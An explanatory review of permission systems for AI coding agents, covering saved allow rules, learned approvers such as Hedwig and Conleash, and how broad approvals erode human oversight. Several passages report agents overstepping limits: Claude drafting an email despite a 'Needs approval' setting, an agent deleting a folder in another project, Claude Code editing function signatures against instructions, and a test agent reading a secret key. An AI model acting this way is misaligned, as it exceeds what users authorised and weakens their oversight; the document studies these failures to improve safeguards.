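# When learned auto-approval rules gradually erode human oversight of AI agents

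## How an AI agent asks permission and how an answer is remembered

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. A mistaken action can destroy work or leak a secret, so most agent products stop the agent before certain actions and ask the user for permission. Answering gets tiresome, so these products also let one answer apply to later actions. Usually the software saves the answer as a written rule. Some research systems go further and fit a model to the user's past answers to predict the next one.

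Each of these shortcuts spares the user a tedious question but also removes a chance to say no. A user who saves one permission after another can end up overseeing very little of what the agent does, without ever deciding to give up that oversight.

### From a tool call to a prompt

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its input. An ordinary program around the model carries out the request. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, this program also enforces the permission rules. Anthropic explains that instructions to the model can change what it attempts, but not what the program allows. Because the program carries out the requests, it can pause before running one and show the user a permission prompt, where the user can allow or refuse the action.

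A developer is working on a web application with Claude Code in Manual mode, which asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. She asks for a bug fix. The agent changes some code and, to check its work, calls the shell tool with `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests. The program then shows a prompt, the same one Anthropic uses as its illustration, with the description "Run the test suite", the command and four possible answers. The developer can say no or approve only this run. She can also approve it and have the program stop asking about `npm test *`, or approve it and switch the session to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in her place.

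A user who approves or rejects a single action can add a written comment for the agent. Rejecting an action without a comment normally stops the agent's work. Users can't add comments to answers that cover later actions.

A few minutes later the agent has changed another file and asks to run the tests again. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) points out that one request, such as "refactor the authentication module", can set off dozens of prompts, because each file write, shell command and call to an outside service may need its own approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users face "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day and approve 97% of the prompts. Suppose that thirty of the developer's prompts on an ordinary day concern `npm test`. In a five-day week, she makes 150 decisions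 about that command if she approves each run separately, but only one if she picks the second answer at the first prompt.

### Allow, ask and deny

Claude Code checks three kinds of rule before it shows a prompt. A deny rule blocks a matching action, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run without one. The program checks them in that order and applies the first match, even if another rule is more specific. In Anthropic's example, a user denies every command beginning with `aws`, the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud services. An allow rule for `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored data, then has no effect.

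OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has the same three outcomes, named allow, prompt and forbidden. When several rules match a command, Codex applies the strictest one, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. That document still labelled the feature experimental in May 2026.

This order gives the developer some protection if she approves something hastily, because a saved approval cannot override a prohibition. But someone has to have written that prohibition, and the prompt only lets her save approvals, not refusals. To create an ask or deny rule, she has to open a separate permissions dialog or edit a settings file.

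Many actions match no rule. How Claude Code handles them depends on the type of action and the current mode. In Manual mode, it reads files in the project and runs a built-in list of read-only commands, such as `ls` (list files) and `grep` (search text), without asking. Another mode automatically accepts file edits and common file commands, including deletion, in the working directory. A third refuses anything the user has not approved in advance, and a fourth skips nearly every prompt. Deny rules still apply in all of these modes.

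### Scope, lifetime and place

A standing permission is any stored decision that lets later actions run without a new prompt. Its scope is the set of actions it allows. In `npm test *`, the asterisk stands for any text, so the scope includes `npm test` alone or followed by anything else. A standing permission may last for one session, meaning one continuous run of the agent, or indefinitely. Where the software stores it determines which projects and people it affects.

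The usual choices in a permission prompt are "once", "for this session" and "always", though the wording varies. A copy of the Codex documentation hosted on Mintlify lists four answers: accept once, accept for the session, accept and add to policy, and decline. OpenAI's own *Rules* confirms the third option, in which Codex writes the command to a rules file for future runs. The pattern also exists outside coding. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, before ChatGPT acts through a connected app, for instance to send an email, the user may see choices to deny, allow once, allow low-risk actions or allow always. The choices depend on the account and the action.

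| Answer | What may run later without a prompt | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: yes | Nothing | This action only |
| Claude Code: lasting yes to a file edit | File changes that the option names | Until the session ends |
| Claude Code: lasting yes to `npm test *` | Commands that match the pattern | Until someone removes the rule |
| Claude Code: switch to auto mode | Actions that the second model lets through | The session, unless the user switches back |
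| Codex: add to the allow list | Commands with the same opening words | Until someone removes the rule |
| ChatGPT: allow low-risk actions | Low-risk actions through the same connected account | Until the user changes the setting |

According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, in an edition from May 2026, Claude Code remembers approval of a file edit for one session but remembers approval of a shell command permanently for that project and command. This is a little surprising, because a shell command can do far more than an edit. However, the saved rule names a particular command, and Claude Code offers permanent approval only when the prompt can show everything it would allow.

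Claude Code normally saves the developer's rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` at the root of her repository, the folder that holds a project and its history. The rule then applies to every future session anywhere in that repository, but the agent will ask about `npm test` again if she starts work in a different one. Codex saves its rule in the user's own settings, at `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`, which it loads at startup, so a very similar click applies to all of that user's projects.

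Permissions can also apply to people who never saw the prompt. A team can keep Claude Code's shared permission settings in version control, the system that distributes the project's files to everyone working on it. A new colleague who copies the project then starts with rules someone else chose, perhaps months earlier and for a different task.

### Asking at every action or only at a boundary

Codex makes a different design choice from the one that led to the developer's thirty prompts. On her own machine, it runs commands inside a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can by default write only within the current workspace and has no network access. It edits files and runs commands within those limits without asking, and asks before going beyond them. The same `npm test` would therefore normally run without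 a prompt, unless the tests had to contact a server or write a file outside the workspace.

A sandbox removes many prompts, and its limits stay the same however often the user says yes. In Codex, she can save an allow rule that lets matching commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Each saved answer in Codex therefore covers an action with wider reach than most of those Claude Code asks about in Manual mode.

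By September 2026, the permission menu for Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app could offer three modes, according to OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"). In the first, the user decides on the agent's requests to cross its permission boundary. In the second, a model decides instead, but the boundary is the same. The third, full access, lets the agent edit any file on the computer and use the network without approval.

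### Four ways to decide whether an action runs

In the simplest arrangement, the agent asks permission for every action except harmless reads. Claude Code worked roughly like this by default until 2026. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, called that default purposely conservative and acknowledged that users could not start a large task and walk away, because the agent would keep stopping to ask for approval. Anthropic has since made auto mode the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions and for the editor VS Code. Manual mode still exists, so the developer in the example must have chosen it or kept it from an older configuration. Codex used to have a comparably strict setting, `untrusted`, which let only known-safe read commands run without approval. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has retired it.

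In the second arrangement, the user saves an allow rule, deciding once that a whole class of actions may go ahead, and the program applies the rule mechanically. The rule is explicit, so the developer can find, read and delete it, but she may not have written it herself. Claude Code's prompt drafts the pattern `npm test *` for her, and Codex may also propose a pattern when it asks to leave the sandbox. OpenAI advises users to review such suggestions carefully before accepting them.

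A learned approver replaces the pattern with a model, fitted to a user's past decisions, that predicts whether the user would approve the next action. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a proof of concept for coding agents. The system records approvals and denials, adjusts a small statistical model after each decision, and keeps a separate model for each repository. It scores each proposed action. If the score is high enough, the action runs silently and appears only in a summary at the end of the session. If the score falls in a middle band, the action runs with a visible note. Below that, the system stops and asks the user. Users can also set hard limits, which the system checks before it uses the model.

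With saved rules, a developer has to choose "don't ask again" before an approval is remembered. A learned approver counts every plain yes towards future permission, including one she meant for a single occasion, and no single click marks when the prompts stop. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of proposed permission systems and commercial agents, Michael and Roesner (2026) object to designs that update their policies from such answers and give users no way to prevent or reverse the update. These designs assume that a decision made once holds in all later circumstances.

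In the last arrangement, an automated reviewer, which is a separate model, allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode in Claude Code works this way, as does Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex, where a second agent assesses each request to leave the sandbox against the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact. The reviewer may consider what the user asked for in the current task, but it does not need a history of her approvals. Unlike a learned approver, which predicts the user's answer, it judges whether the action is acceptable, so it can block an action she would have approved.

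Real products combine these arrangements, and the order in which they apply affects which actions get reviewed. In Claude Code's auto mode, saved permission rules still take effect before the reviewer sees an action, except that Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code while auto mode is on. A narrower rule that the developer saved in Manual mode can therefore keep exempting the commands it covers from review after she switches to auto mode, and she may well have forgotten the rule by then.

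Users also can't always tell from an on-screen label which arrangement is in use. In late spring 2026, Michael and Roesner tried Anthropic's general chatbot, Claude, with a tool set to "Needs approval". Most people would take that to mean Claude would ask before using the tool, but it created an email draft without asking. When the researchers questioned this, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request.

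## What a saved approval covers beyond the action approved

The developer approved one run of `npm test`, and Claude Code saved `npm test *`. By adding the wildcard, Claude Code guessed which future commands count as the same request. Any system that remembers approvals has to make such a guess, usually from a single example.

Storing exactly what she approved would be the cautious choice, but it wouldn't save many prompts, because agents vary their commands. Suppose ten of her thirty daily test runs use the bare command and the other twenty name a test file or add an option. A rule for the exact command spares her ten prompts a day, while a rule for anything beginning with `npm test` spares her all thirty. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) calls the narrow approach overfitting. The list of rules keeps growing as the agent changes temporary file names, and the user still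 has to answer prompts.

### Exact command, opening words, tool, folder or category

Each rule in this table would have allowed the run that the developer approved. They differ in what else they allow.

| What the software saves | What may later run without a prompt | A later action the rule would allow |
|---|---|---|
| The exact command, `npm test` | That command and no variation of it | The same command after the tests have changed |
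| A prefix, `npm test *` | The test command with anything after it | Running only the login tests |
| A shorter prefix, `npm *` | Every command of the npm tool | Installing an outside package, or publishing the project |
| The whole shell tool | Any shell command | Deleting a folder, or uploading code to a server |
| The project folder | Any action on files inside it | Deleting work that she has not saved elsewhere |
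| A category, "running tests" | Whatever the software classes as a test | A test suite that writes to a live database |

Small details of a pattern can change which commands it covers. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, `ls *` matches `ls -la`, which lists files with details, but not `lsof`, a different program that shows which files are open. Without the space, `ls*` matches both. One of Anthropic's sample configurations allows `npm run *`, which covers every script a project defines by name. If the developer's project has a script called `deploy`, that rule lets the agent release her application to its users.

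Products also differ in how far they generalise from a single approval. CodeBuddy, another coding agent, saves what its *Permission Rules* calls the "most stable prefix" of the approved command, so the software picks how many words to keep. In GitHub's Copilot CLI, a user who permanently approves one web address approves its whole domain, and GitHub notes that this applies in all of that user's sessions. JAATO, a small open-source framework, goes further. According to its *Permission System*, a plain "yes" allows the current call and also "learns" the tool, and a user who means only this call has to answer "once". In Claude Code, a plain "yes" grants no standing permission, so someone who moves to JAATO and keeps typing "yes" would start granting them.

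Folder rules are easy to misread because the folder may determine either when the rule is active or which files the agent can touch. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who chooses to always allow a file-search tool while working in `/project/sales/`. The rule is active only in that project, but the tool can still search the user's entire home directory. This happens with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code has fairly detailed rules for its built-in tools, but that a saved approval for an MCP tool covers the whole tool.

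Some research systems let people grant permission in terms closer to their own concerns. With *AC4A* (2026), a user can write a request, such as granting access to the calendar for July, and the software turns it into a formal permission for the user to check. These permissions can overlap, so removing one may leave the access in place under another. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set one rule for each category of consequence before a simulated day began. A category is easier to think about than a command pattern, but a person or software must assign each action to a category, and a wrong assignment changes what the rule allows.

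### Why a rule for Python allows almost anything

Unlike a rule for `npm test *`, a rule for `python *` doesn't fix even roughly what the command is for. The Python interpreter runs whatever code it is given, and the text after `python` either contains that code or names the file that holds it. The rule therefore allows an agent to delete files, read stored passwords, contact a server or start other programs, within whatever limits the operating system sets. Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, raises the same problem.

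An agent working on data analysis may write a new short script every few minutes, and a rule for the last script won't match the next one, so people have a reason to want broader rules. A single click can also grant broad approval. GitHub lists `node` among the commands that need approval in Copilot CLI, and one of the possible answers allows the approved tool with any options for the rest of the session.

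Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had manually created an allow rule for Bash, the tool that runs shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had interpreter rules, such as one for any Python command, which it calls "essentially equivalent in practice". The share was still rising, and auto mode now sets such broad rules aside.

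Anthropic doesn't say what the 5% and the 43% are shares of. If they are shares of all active command-line users, 48% of those users had a rule that allowed nearly anything, and only 1.5% had written narrower rules and nothing broader. If they are shares of the users who had written a rule, the 48% falls to about 24% of all active users. So roughly a quarter to a half of active command-line users had given the agent nearly free use of the shell, at least in the projects where their rules applied.

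The snapshot covers rules that people created manually, and Anthropic counts clicks on "don't ask again" separately. It therefore can't show the breadth of the rules that the prompt drafts for users, or whether someone who allowed `python` understood how much that included. Some surely did and accepted the risk, for instance on a machine with nothing valuable on it. Anthropic published the numbers while arguing that auto mode should replace manual prompts, so it had a reason to stress how permissive manual settings had become.

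### Drawing a boundary around what the user approved

Conleash, the system that Li and colleagues built, tries to make saved permissions both reusable and narrow. It sits between the agent and its MCP tools and describes every tool call in four parts:

- where the input comes from, such as one file, its folder, the rest of the computer or the internet;
- where the output goes;
- whether the data is sensitive;
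- what the call does, such as reading, writing, deleting or running a program.

Li and colleagues call this description a boundary. They write it as φ = ⟨lᵢ, lₒ, τ, E⟩, for input location, output location, sensitivity (or "taint") and effects. Boundaries can contain one another. A single file lies within its folder, which lies within the local machine, and permission to read and write includes permission to read. A new call φ fits within a saved approval φ′ only if it fits in all four parts:

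φ ⊑ φ′ if and only if lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′, lₒ ⊑ lₒ′, τ ⊑ τ′ and E ⊑ E′.

Suppose a user has allowed the agent to read non-sensitive files in the project folder into its working context. The agent then tries to read `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps encrypted passwords. The action still matches the approval in its effect, which is reading, and in its output, which goes to the agent's context. But the file is outside the project and its contents are sensitive, so Conleash asks the user, as it would for either mismatch alone.

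Users can also write fixed prohibitions in plain language, such as never sending files outside the project to external recipients. Conleash translates these into formal rules that no later approval can override. If several ordinary rules cover a call, Conleash follows the most specific ones, and if those conflict, it asks the user.

A language model classifies each call into the four parts, and a conventional logic program then makes the decision. The same classification and rules always produce the same decision, but the model can misclassify a call. Running code is hard to handle even with this design, because nobody can predict everything an arbitrary program will do. Conleash marks the output of any such program as sensitive, which limits where the agent can send it later.

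Each answer from the user can refine the boundary. If the agent wants to read `/project/src/lib/utils.py`, the prompt can let the user allow reads of only that file, everything in `lib`, or everything under `src`. Conleash saves the choice as a rule. Widening the location doesn't change the rest of the rule, so permission to read all of `src` does not include permission to write there.

Li and colleagues also describe an ideal version, in which the software looks for the best set of rules that reproduces every decision so far. One measure of "best" they suggest is the fewest rules. But if a user has only ever said yes, a single rule allowing everything would reproduce that history, and no set of rules could be smaller. The working system avoids this by offering a few candidate rules and letting the user choose, which brings back some of the effort that the ideal version would save.

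### A deletion in the wrong project

One of the recorded sessions that Li and colleagues used to test Conleash shows why the boundary is useful. The agent was working in `/home/user/projectA/`, and the user's consent covered only that project, but the agent later deleted a folder under `/home/user/projectB/`.

Suppose, generously, that this consent included deleting files. A rule for the whole file tool would allow the second deletion because it uses the same tool. A rule for the category "local file operations" would also allow it, because both folders are on the same computer. In Conleash, the effect fits the saved boundary but the location does not, because project B is outside project A, so the system stops and asks the user. If the user had also prohibited deleting anything outside project A, Conleash would have blocked the action without asking.

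The user may have wanted that folder deleted, but Conleash detects only that nobody has yet approved deletions there.

The full test used 50 sessions from six developers at two companies, who worked with GitHub's Copilot in the editor VS Code and tools connected through MCP. Li and colleagues labelled 291 of the sessions' 1,435 tool calls as boundary crossings and replayed the sessions through several permission systems. Conleash detected 278 crossings, or 95.5%. "Always allow" rules for a whole tool detected none, because they never prompt the user again after the first approval. Claude Code's auto mode stopped six. Li and colleagues don't treat that as a defect, since auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves and does not track what a user has authorised.

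The 95.5% result is based on Conleash's own definition of a boundary crossing. It shows that the software applies that definition reliably to real work, but not how many of the 291 actions the developers would have refused.

### How often Conleash interrupts

Li and colleagues report neither false alarms nor the number of prompts for those 50 sessions. This is a serious gap, because a system that asked about every call would have detected all 291 crossings. If each of the 278 detected crossings had produced one prompt, the developers would have faced five or six per session, plus any false alarms.

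On a separate benchmark of 984 sequences of tool calls, which a language model generated and the researchers reviewed, Conleash let 98.3% of the calls within the approved boundary run without a prompt, so it needlessly interrupted about one in sixty. It flagged 99.4% of the calls it should have flagged, and 97.9% of its flags were correct. The needless prompts came mostly from inconsistent classification, when Conleash judged a later use of a tool more strictly than the one the user had approved. The benchmark's correct answers came from simulating Conleash's own procedure, so these numbers again measure how well the software follows its rules.

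In a study with 16 people, earlier approvals let only 41.9% of tool calls run without a prompt. The share was low partly because the researchers designed four of the six tasks they used to compare interfaces so that the agent would overreach. In one, the agent fixed a bug as asked and then read a secret key from outside the project. Ordinary work would presumably involve less overreach, but the study can't show how much less.

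Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash, against 13.3% with an interface that offered only whole-tool permissions, and 15 of the 16 preferred Conleash. Li and colleagues see the increase in lasting permissions as a gain for security, because each one in Conleash had a limited scope. This is plausible, since people may hesitate to approve a whole email tool forever but be happy to approve emails to one company. But participants also saved permissions three and a half times as often, and the study doesn't measure whether many narrow rules together allow less than a few broad ones.

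Conleash is also currently slow. Classifying a call takes 4.69 seconds on average, while checking the rules takes about 0.008 seconds. The real sessions averaged 29 calls, so classification would add more than two minutes to a typical session, though Li and colleagues expect that preparing and storing classifications in advance would remove most of the delay. Conleash can't express some limits that users might want, such as "allow for today", and when someone forbids inviting external guests to a meeting, it can't distinguish colleagues' email addresses from outsiders'.

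### When the next case is different

Even a carefully written rule rests on the assumption that the user would answer the same way next time. Li and colleagues had their 16 participants spend about 40 minutes on tasks that tested permission systems, then showed them four situations in which an "always allow" later permitted something more serious than the original action. In all four, most participants said they had not expected it, and the median level of concern was the highest on the scale. Because they had just done the tasks, they were probably more alert to the issue than most users.

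*PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a survey in which 203 US adults imagined training a personal assistant and decided which apps could receive which data. The same person would often share a type of data, such as location, with one app or for one purpose but not another. A rule that stores only "location: yes" omits the app and purpose that the person's answer depended on.

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test bed for studying such problems. It combines an agent that can run different permission designs with software that evaluates them automatically. The paper compares six permission assistants in three scenarios. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* summarizes the evaluation and reports that one assistant turned a single local decision into a broader rule, and that a rule that suited the first case did not always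 fit a later one.

Brigham and colleagues introduce the problem with an example in which someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and the agent has to decide whether to forward them. The sender may or may not be a relative, and perhaps only the user knows. Suppose the user recognises a cousin and says yes, and the agent saves a rule to share reunion details with people who ask. The user's answer was right, but it depended on recognising the cousin. The saved rule leaves that out, so it would also cover a request from a stranger, who could be the next sender.

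Janus used three kinds of synthetic responder in place of real users. The experiment can therefore show that a generalised rule may misfire, but it provides little evidence of how often people would accept such a rule or notice the mistake. In the broader results, user input could considerably strengthen privacy and security, and AI assistance could reduce the effort of deciding, but no assistant did best in every setting.

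Most research proposals avoid the problem by not reusing individual answers in this way. Of the 21 that Michael and Roesner surveyed, three have the user judge individual requests as they arise, and only two of those, IsolateGPT and GAAP, apply the answer mechanically to later requests.

Software practitioners who use agents seem to want a distinction that saved rules don't make. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a follow-up survey, found that they care about whether an action matches what they wanted as well as whether the system allows it, and recommends that permission systems keep these two questions separate. For the developer, `npm run *` would determine only whether an action is allowed, so it would permit a deployment even when she had asked only for a bug fix.

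## Systems that learn from a user's past approvals

An allow rule such as `npm run *` depends only on the text of a command. A model fitted to a developer's past decisions can use other information, such as how many files the agent has just changed, whether the last tests failed, and whether she refused something similar yesterday, and she doesn't have to write any patterns.

Some products already use past approvals in a limited way. Claude Code has a command, `/fewer-permission-prompts`, that searches a user's history for possible allow rules. According to *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve*, a post on the developer blog of the Japanese technology company Classmethod, the command scans the 50 most recent sessions, presents up to 20 tool calls that appeared at least three times, and merges them into the project's settings. In the blog's trial, the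 scan covered 565 shell calls and 52 calls to MCP tools but produced only four new rules, all for tools that retrieve documents. Common read-only commands didn't qualify because Claude Code already runs them without asking. The command counts calls across all of a user's projects, so a tool used in one project can become a candidate in another.

The result is still a list of rules she can read and delete. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a product could also learn its approval thresholds directly from the user's behaviour. For example, if a user always approves web searches, the agent would stop asking about them. Hedwig, the research prototype introduced earlier, applies this idea to changes in a developer's code.

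### The case for learning

Shukla and colleagues designed Hedwig after surveying 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that slip through review, twelve about losing their understanding of the code, and ten about security. But eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones rather than constantly, and two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

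The researchers think fixed settings serve such people badly. Developers differ in how much they want to review, and one developer may want strict control over some files and very little over others. Preferences also shift as people gain trust in an agent, run into its mistakes or move to higher-stakes work, but a settings file stays the same until someone remembers to edit it. Many developers discover how much oversight they want only by working with the agent, so they can't specify it in advance.

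This argument is reasonable, but the evidence that preferences change is weaker than the evidence that they differ, because it comes from the engineers' own reports rather than a record of their decisions over several months.

### How Hedwig scores an action

When the agent proposes to read or write a file, Hedwig first checks the action against the user's hard constraints. The user can write these in ordinary language, such as "never write to files under config/prod/". Hedwig shows her its interpretation and, once she confirms it, enforces the constraint regardless of what she has approved in the past.

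If no constraint decides the matter, Hedwig uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It multiplies each measured feature of the action by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

score = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Each x is a feature, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. Shukla and colleagues name eight of the 13 features:

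- the size of the change;
- its "blast radius", or how much else it could affect;
- the risk of that type of change, which is high for the interfaces that other code relies on (APIs) and low for tests and documentation;
- the number of earlier approvals;
- the number of earlier denials;
- whether the change touches security-related files;
- the record of failed checks;
- the agent's own stated confidence.

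Hedwig doesn't yet consider whether the user could undo the change, an omission that the researchers acknowledge.

The weights start from values that reflect the designers' engineering judgment. After each decision by the developer, Hedwig adjusts them by stochastic gradient descent. In its standard form for logistic regression, the adjustment is

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η(y − score)xᵢ,

where y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The more an answer differs from the score, the further the weights move. Because each repository has its own weights, what Hedwig learns in one project carries over to later sessions there but not to other projects.

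The coding model never receives the scores or weights. It does receive some of the user's past corrections and instructions, which Hedwig stores as short texts and adds to later prompts when they seem relevant. These texts can change what the agent attempts, while the regression determines whether an attempt needs approval.

In the researchers' demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 ran silently. Those that scored between 0.20 and 0.90 ran with a flag for later inspection. The agent stopped to ask the user only when an action scored below 0.20.

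That lower limit of 0.20 is very permissive if one reads the score as the probability that the user would say yes. An action scoring 0.25 would run even though the user would refuse it three times in four. Let c be the harm to the user of being asked a question, H the harm of an unwanted action, and p the probability that she approves. Asking is worthwhile when (1 − p)H is greater than c, so she should set the limit at p = 1 − c/H. A limit of 0.20 makes sense only if an interruption is 80% as bad as an unwanted action. Yet Shukla and colleagues themselves argue that letting an unreviewed API change through is worse than asking a needless question, which they say takes two seconds of a developer's time.

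There is some justification for the 0.20 limit. The researchers don't present the score as an accurate probability, the flag gives the user a chance to repair the damage, and the developer in the demonstration had asked for fewer interruptions on low-risk internal changes. The limit also affects learning. When Hedwig asks because the score is below 0.20, a yes differs from the score by more than 0.80 and a no by less than 0.20, so under the standard formula a yes moves the weights more than four times as far as a no. Hedwig also asks for other reasons, such as to get approval for a plan that changes several files, and a refusal in those cases may move the weights further.

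Separately from the regression, Hedwig looks at the user's overall approval rate. If it is 90% or more, Hedwig infers that she prefers fewer check-ins and lets her skip the approval step for low-risk plans. Security-sensitive files, files with a poor record and a strict mode still prevent the skip. A typical Claude Code user would pass this threshold, since by Anthropic's count users approve more than 90% of prompts. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than a preference for fewer check-ins.

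Shukla and colleagues suggest giving recent decisions more weight in future. If a user has approved 194 of 200 requests (97%) and then starts refusing everything, and Hedwig counts her whole history equally, she has to refuse 16 requests in a row before her approval rate falls below 90%.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the developer's agent keeps proposing the same kind of small edit to one file. Let each earlier approval add 0.55 to the total inside the score, and let everything else about the edit add up to −4. After n approvals,

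score = σ(−4 + 0.55n).

These numbers are invented, and the weights stay fixed so that only the number of approvals changes. The bands come from Hedwig's demonstration.

| Approvals counted (n) | −4 + 0.55n | Score | What happens to the next edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | 0.02 | The agent stops and asks |
| 4 | −1.80 | 0.14 | The agent stops and asks |
| 5 | −1.25 | 0.22 | The edit runs with a visible flag |
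| 11 | 2.05 | 0.89 | The edit runs with a visible flag |
| 12 | 2.60 | 0.93 | The edit runs silently |

After the developer's fifth approval, the system stops asking her about the edit in real time, even though neither the edit nor her answer has changed since the fourth. Shukla and colleagues give a similar example, also with five approvals, in which approvals on a utility file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file in later sessions.

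What happens next depends on which edits Hedwig counts as approvals. If it counts only those the developer approved herself, n stays at 5, and the edits keep running with a flag until some other feature changes the score. If it also counts edits that ran without a question, seven more bring n to 12 and the flags disappear too, although she has made no further decision. With an agent that made thirty such edits a day, this would take less than half a day.

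Shukla and colleagues write that Hedwig updates its weights "after each developer decision", which suggests that edits made without asking don't train the model. But the number of prior approvals is also a feature, and the researchers don't say whether those edits increase it. In the demonstration, Hedwig's final report lists seven "deliberate approvals" separately from its check-ins, so the software may count deliberate approvals separately from edits made without asking, but the researchers don't define the term.

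In Hedwig, an approval can raise later scores in two ways. It increases the count of prior approvals, and it adjusts the weights, including the weight on that count. The toy example includes only the first effect.

### Weights that moved the wrong way

Shukla and colleagues invented three fictional developers to show that Hedwig adapts to different people. The cautious developer refuses changes to APIs and data structures. The permissive one approves nearly everything and steps in only over security. The mixed one approves tests and documentation freely but refuses large changes across several files. They generated a small set of decisions for each developer and measured how far the weights moved from their starting values.

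| Feature | Cautious | Permissive | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of the type of change | +0.24 | −0.33 | +0.28 |
| Agent's stated confidence | +0.27 | +0.81 | +0.49 |
| Security-sensitive files | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Earlier denials | −0.27 | −0.83 | −0.50 |

The researchers state that a positive shift pushes towards automatic approval and a negative one towards a check-in. By that definition, the top row is backwards, because training on a developer who refuses risky changes made Hedwig more likely to approve them, while training on the permissive developer made it less likely to. The shift is modest. For a change one standard deviation riskier than average, +0.24 multiplies the odds of approval by e⁰·²⁴, or about 1.27.

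Shukla and colleagues don't explain this. In one sentence of their demonstration, they say that a shift of +0.13 on the same feature penalises API changes and that a shift of +0.51 on confidence rewards confidence. Under their stated convention, only the second description can be right. They may have reversed the sign for the risk feature. Or the model may have attributed the cautious developer's refusals to related features, such as earlier denials, while the risk weight drifted. That can easily happen with 13 overlapping features and about twenty examples.

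Hedwig lets users inspect the learned weights, so a user who checks the risk weight to see whether Hedwig has learned how cautious she is could draw the wrong conclusion.

All three histories also made Hedwig rely more on the agent's stated confidence (see the confidence row). For the permissive developer, confidence one standard deviation above average multiplied the odds of automatic approval by about 2.25, on top of its original effect. Hedwig would therefore automatically approve more mistakes from an agent that is confident when it is wrong.

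### A test on eleven operations

The main evaluation compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two routine programming tasks. The agents had to add a summary feature to a small task-management program, then add an option to filter the summary by priority. Each run involved 11 write operations. Both products used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Shukla and colleagues gave Hedwig 20 synthetic decisions from either a cautious or a permissive developer and replayed them three times. Claude Code instead received written instructions describing the same preferences, or no instructions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then judged which operations each developer would have wanted to review. It selected four for the cautious developer and none for the permissive one.

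| System and developer | Check-ins | Necessary check-ins made | Unnecessary check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig, cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Claude Code, cautious instructions | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Claude Code, no instructions | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Hedwig, permissive | 4 | None needed | 4 |
| Claude Code, permissive instructions | 0 | None needed | 0 |

For the cautious developer, Hedwig made all of the necessary check-ins (a recall of 1.00), while Claude Code with written instructions made half of them (0.50). Claude Code changed two function signatures (the inputs that a function accepts) without asking, although its instructions explicitly required approval. This is fair evidence that a written request to a model is weaker than a check in the program around it.

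The comparison is much weaker evidence about learning. It leaves out Claude Code's built-in permission prompts, which in Manual mode would have stopped every one of these edits. The researchers also didn't run Hedwig with its starting weights and no history, so it is unclear how much of the perfect recall came from the developer's decisions rather than the designers' initial settings. The history did make some difference, since the cautious developer got six check-ins and the permissive one got four. But the permissive developer's 95% approval rate had also triggered the separate preference for fewer check-ins, which alone might explain the gap.

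Each result comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Shukla and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative because they have not yet carried out a formal user study, and they name a controlled study with real developers as the next step. Hedwig appeared as a demonstration at a conference in May 2026 and works as one, but nobody has yet shown that its learned scores match what a real developer wants.

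PlowPilot, a web agent described in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), has at least been tested with real users. It asks for input only when a model predicts that the user is likely to intervene. In a preliminary study, participants rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier collaborative agent, on questions about effort, control, speed and whether the agent followed their preferences. These ratings don't measure whether the agent took actions that participants would have stopped.

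### Predicting what data a person would share

The fullest test of predictions against real people's answers concerns access to personal data. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 US adults for an online study and removed two for invalid responses. *PrivacySIM* appears to describe the same survey. While training their imaginary assistant, participants answered 20 questions about permissions in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, they could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it.

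The researchers then built a predictor from two methods. In the first, they gave OpenAI's o3-mini language model a text description of the participant, including age range, education and attitude to privacy, and some of that person's past decisions. The model predicted the person's answer to a new request and gave a confidence level. This method needs no retraining, so it can handle new types of data.

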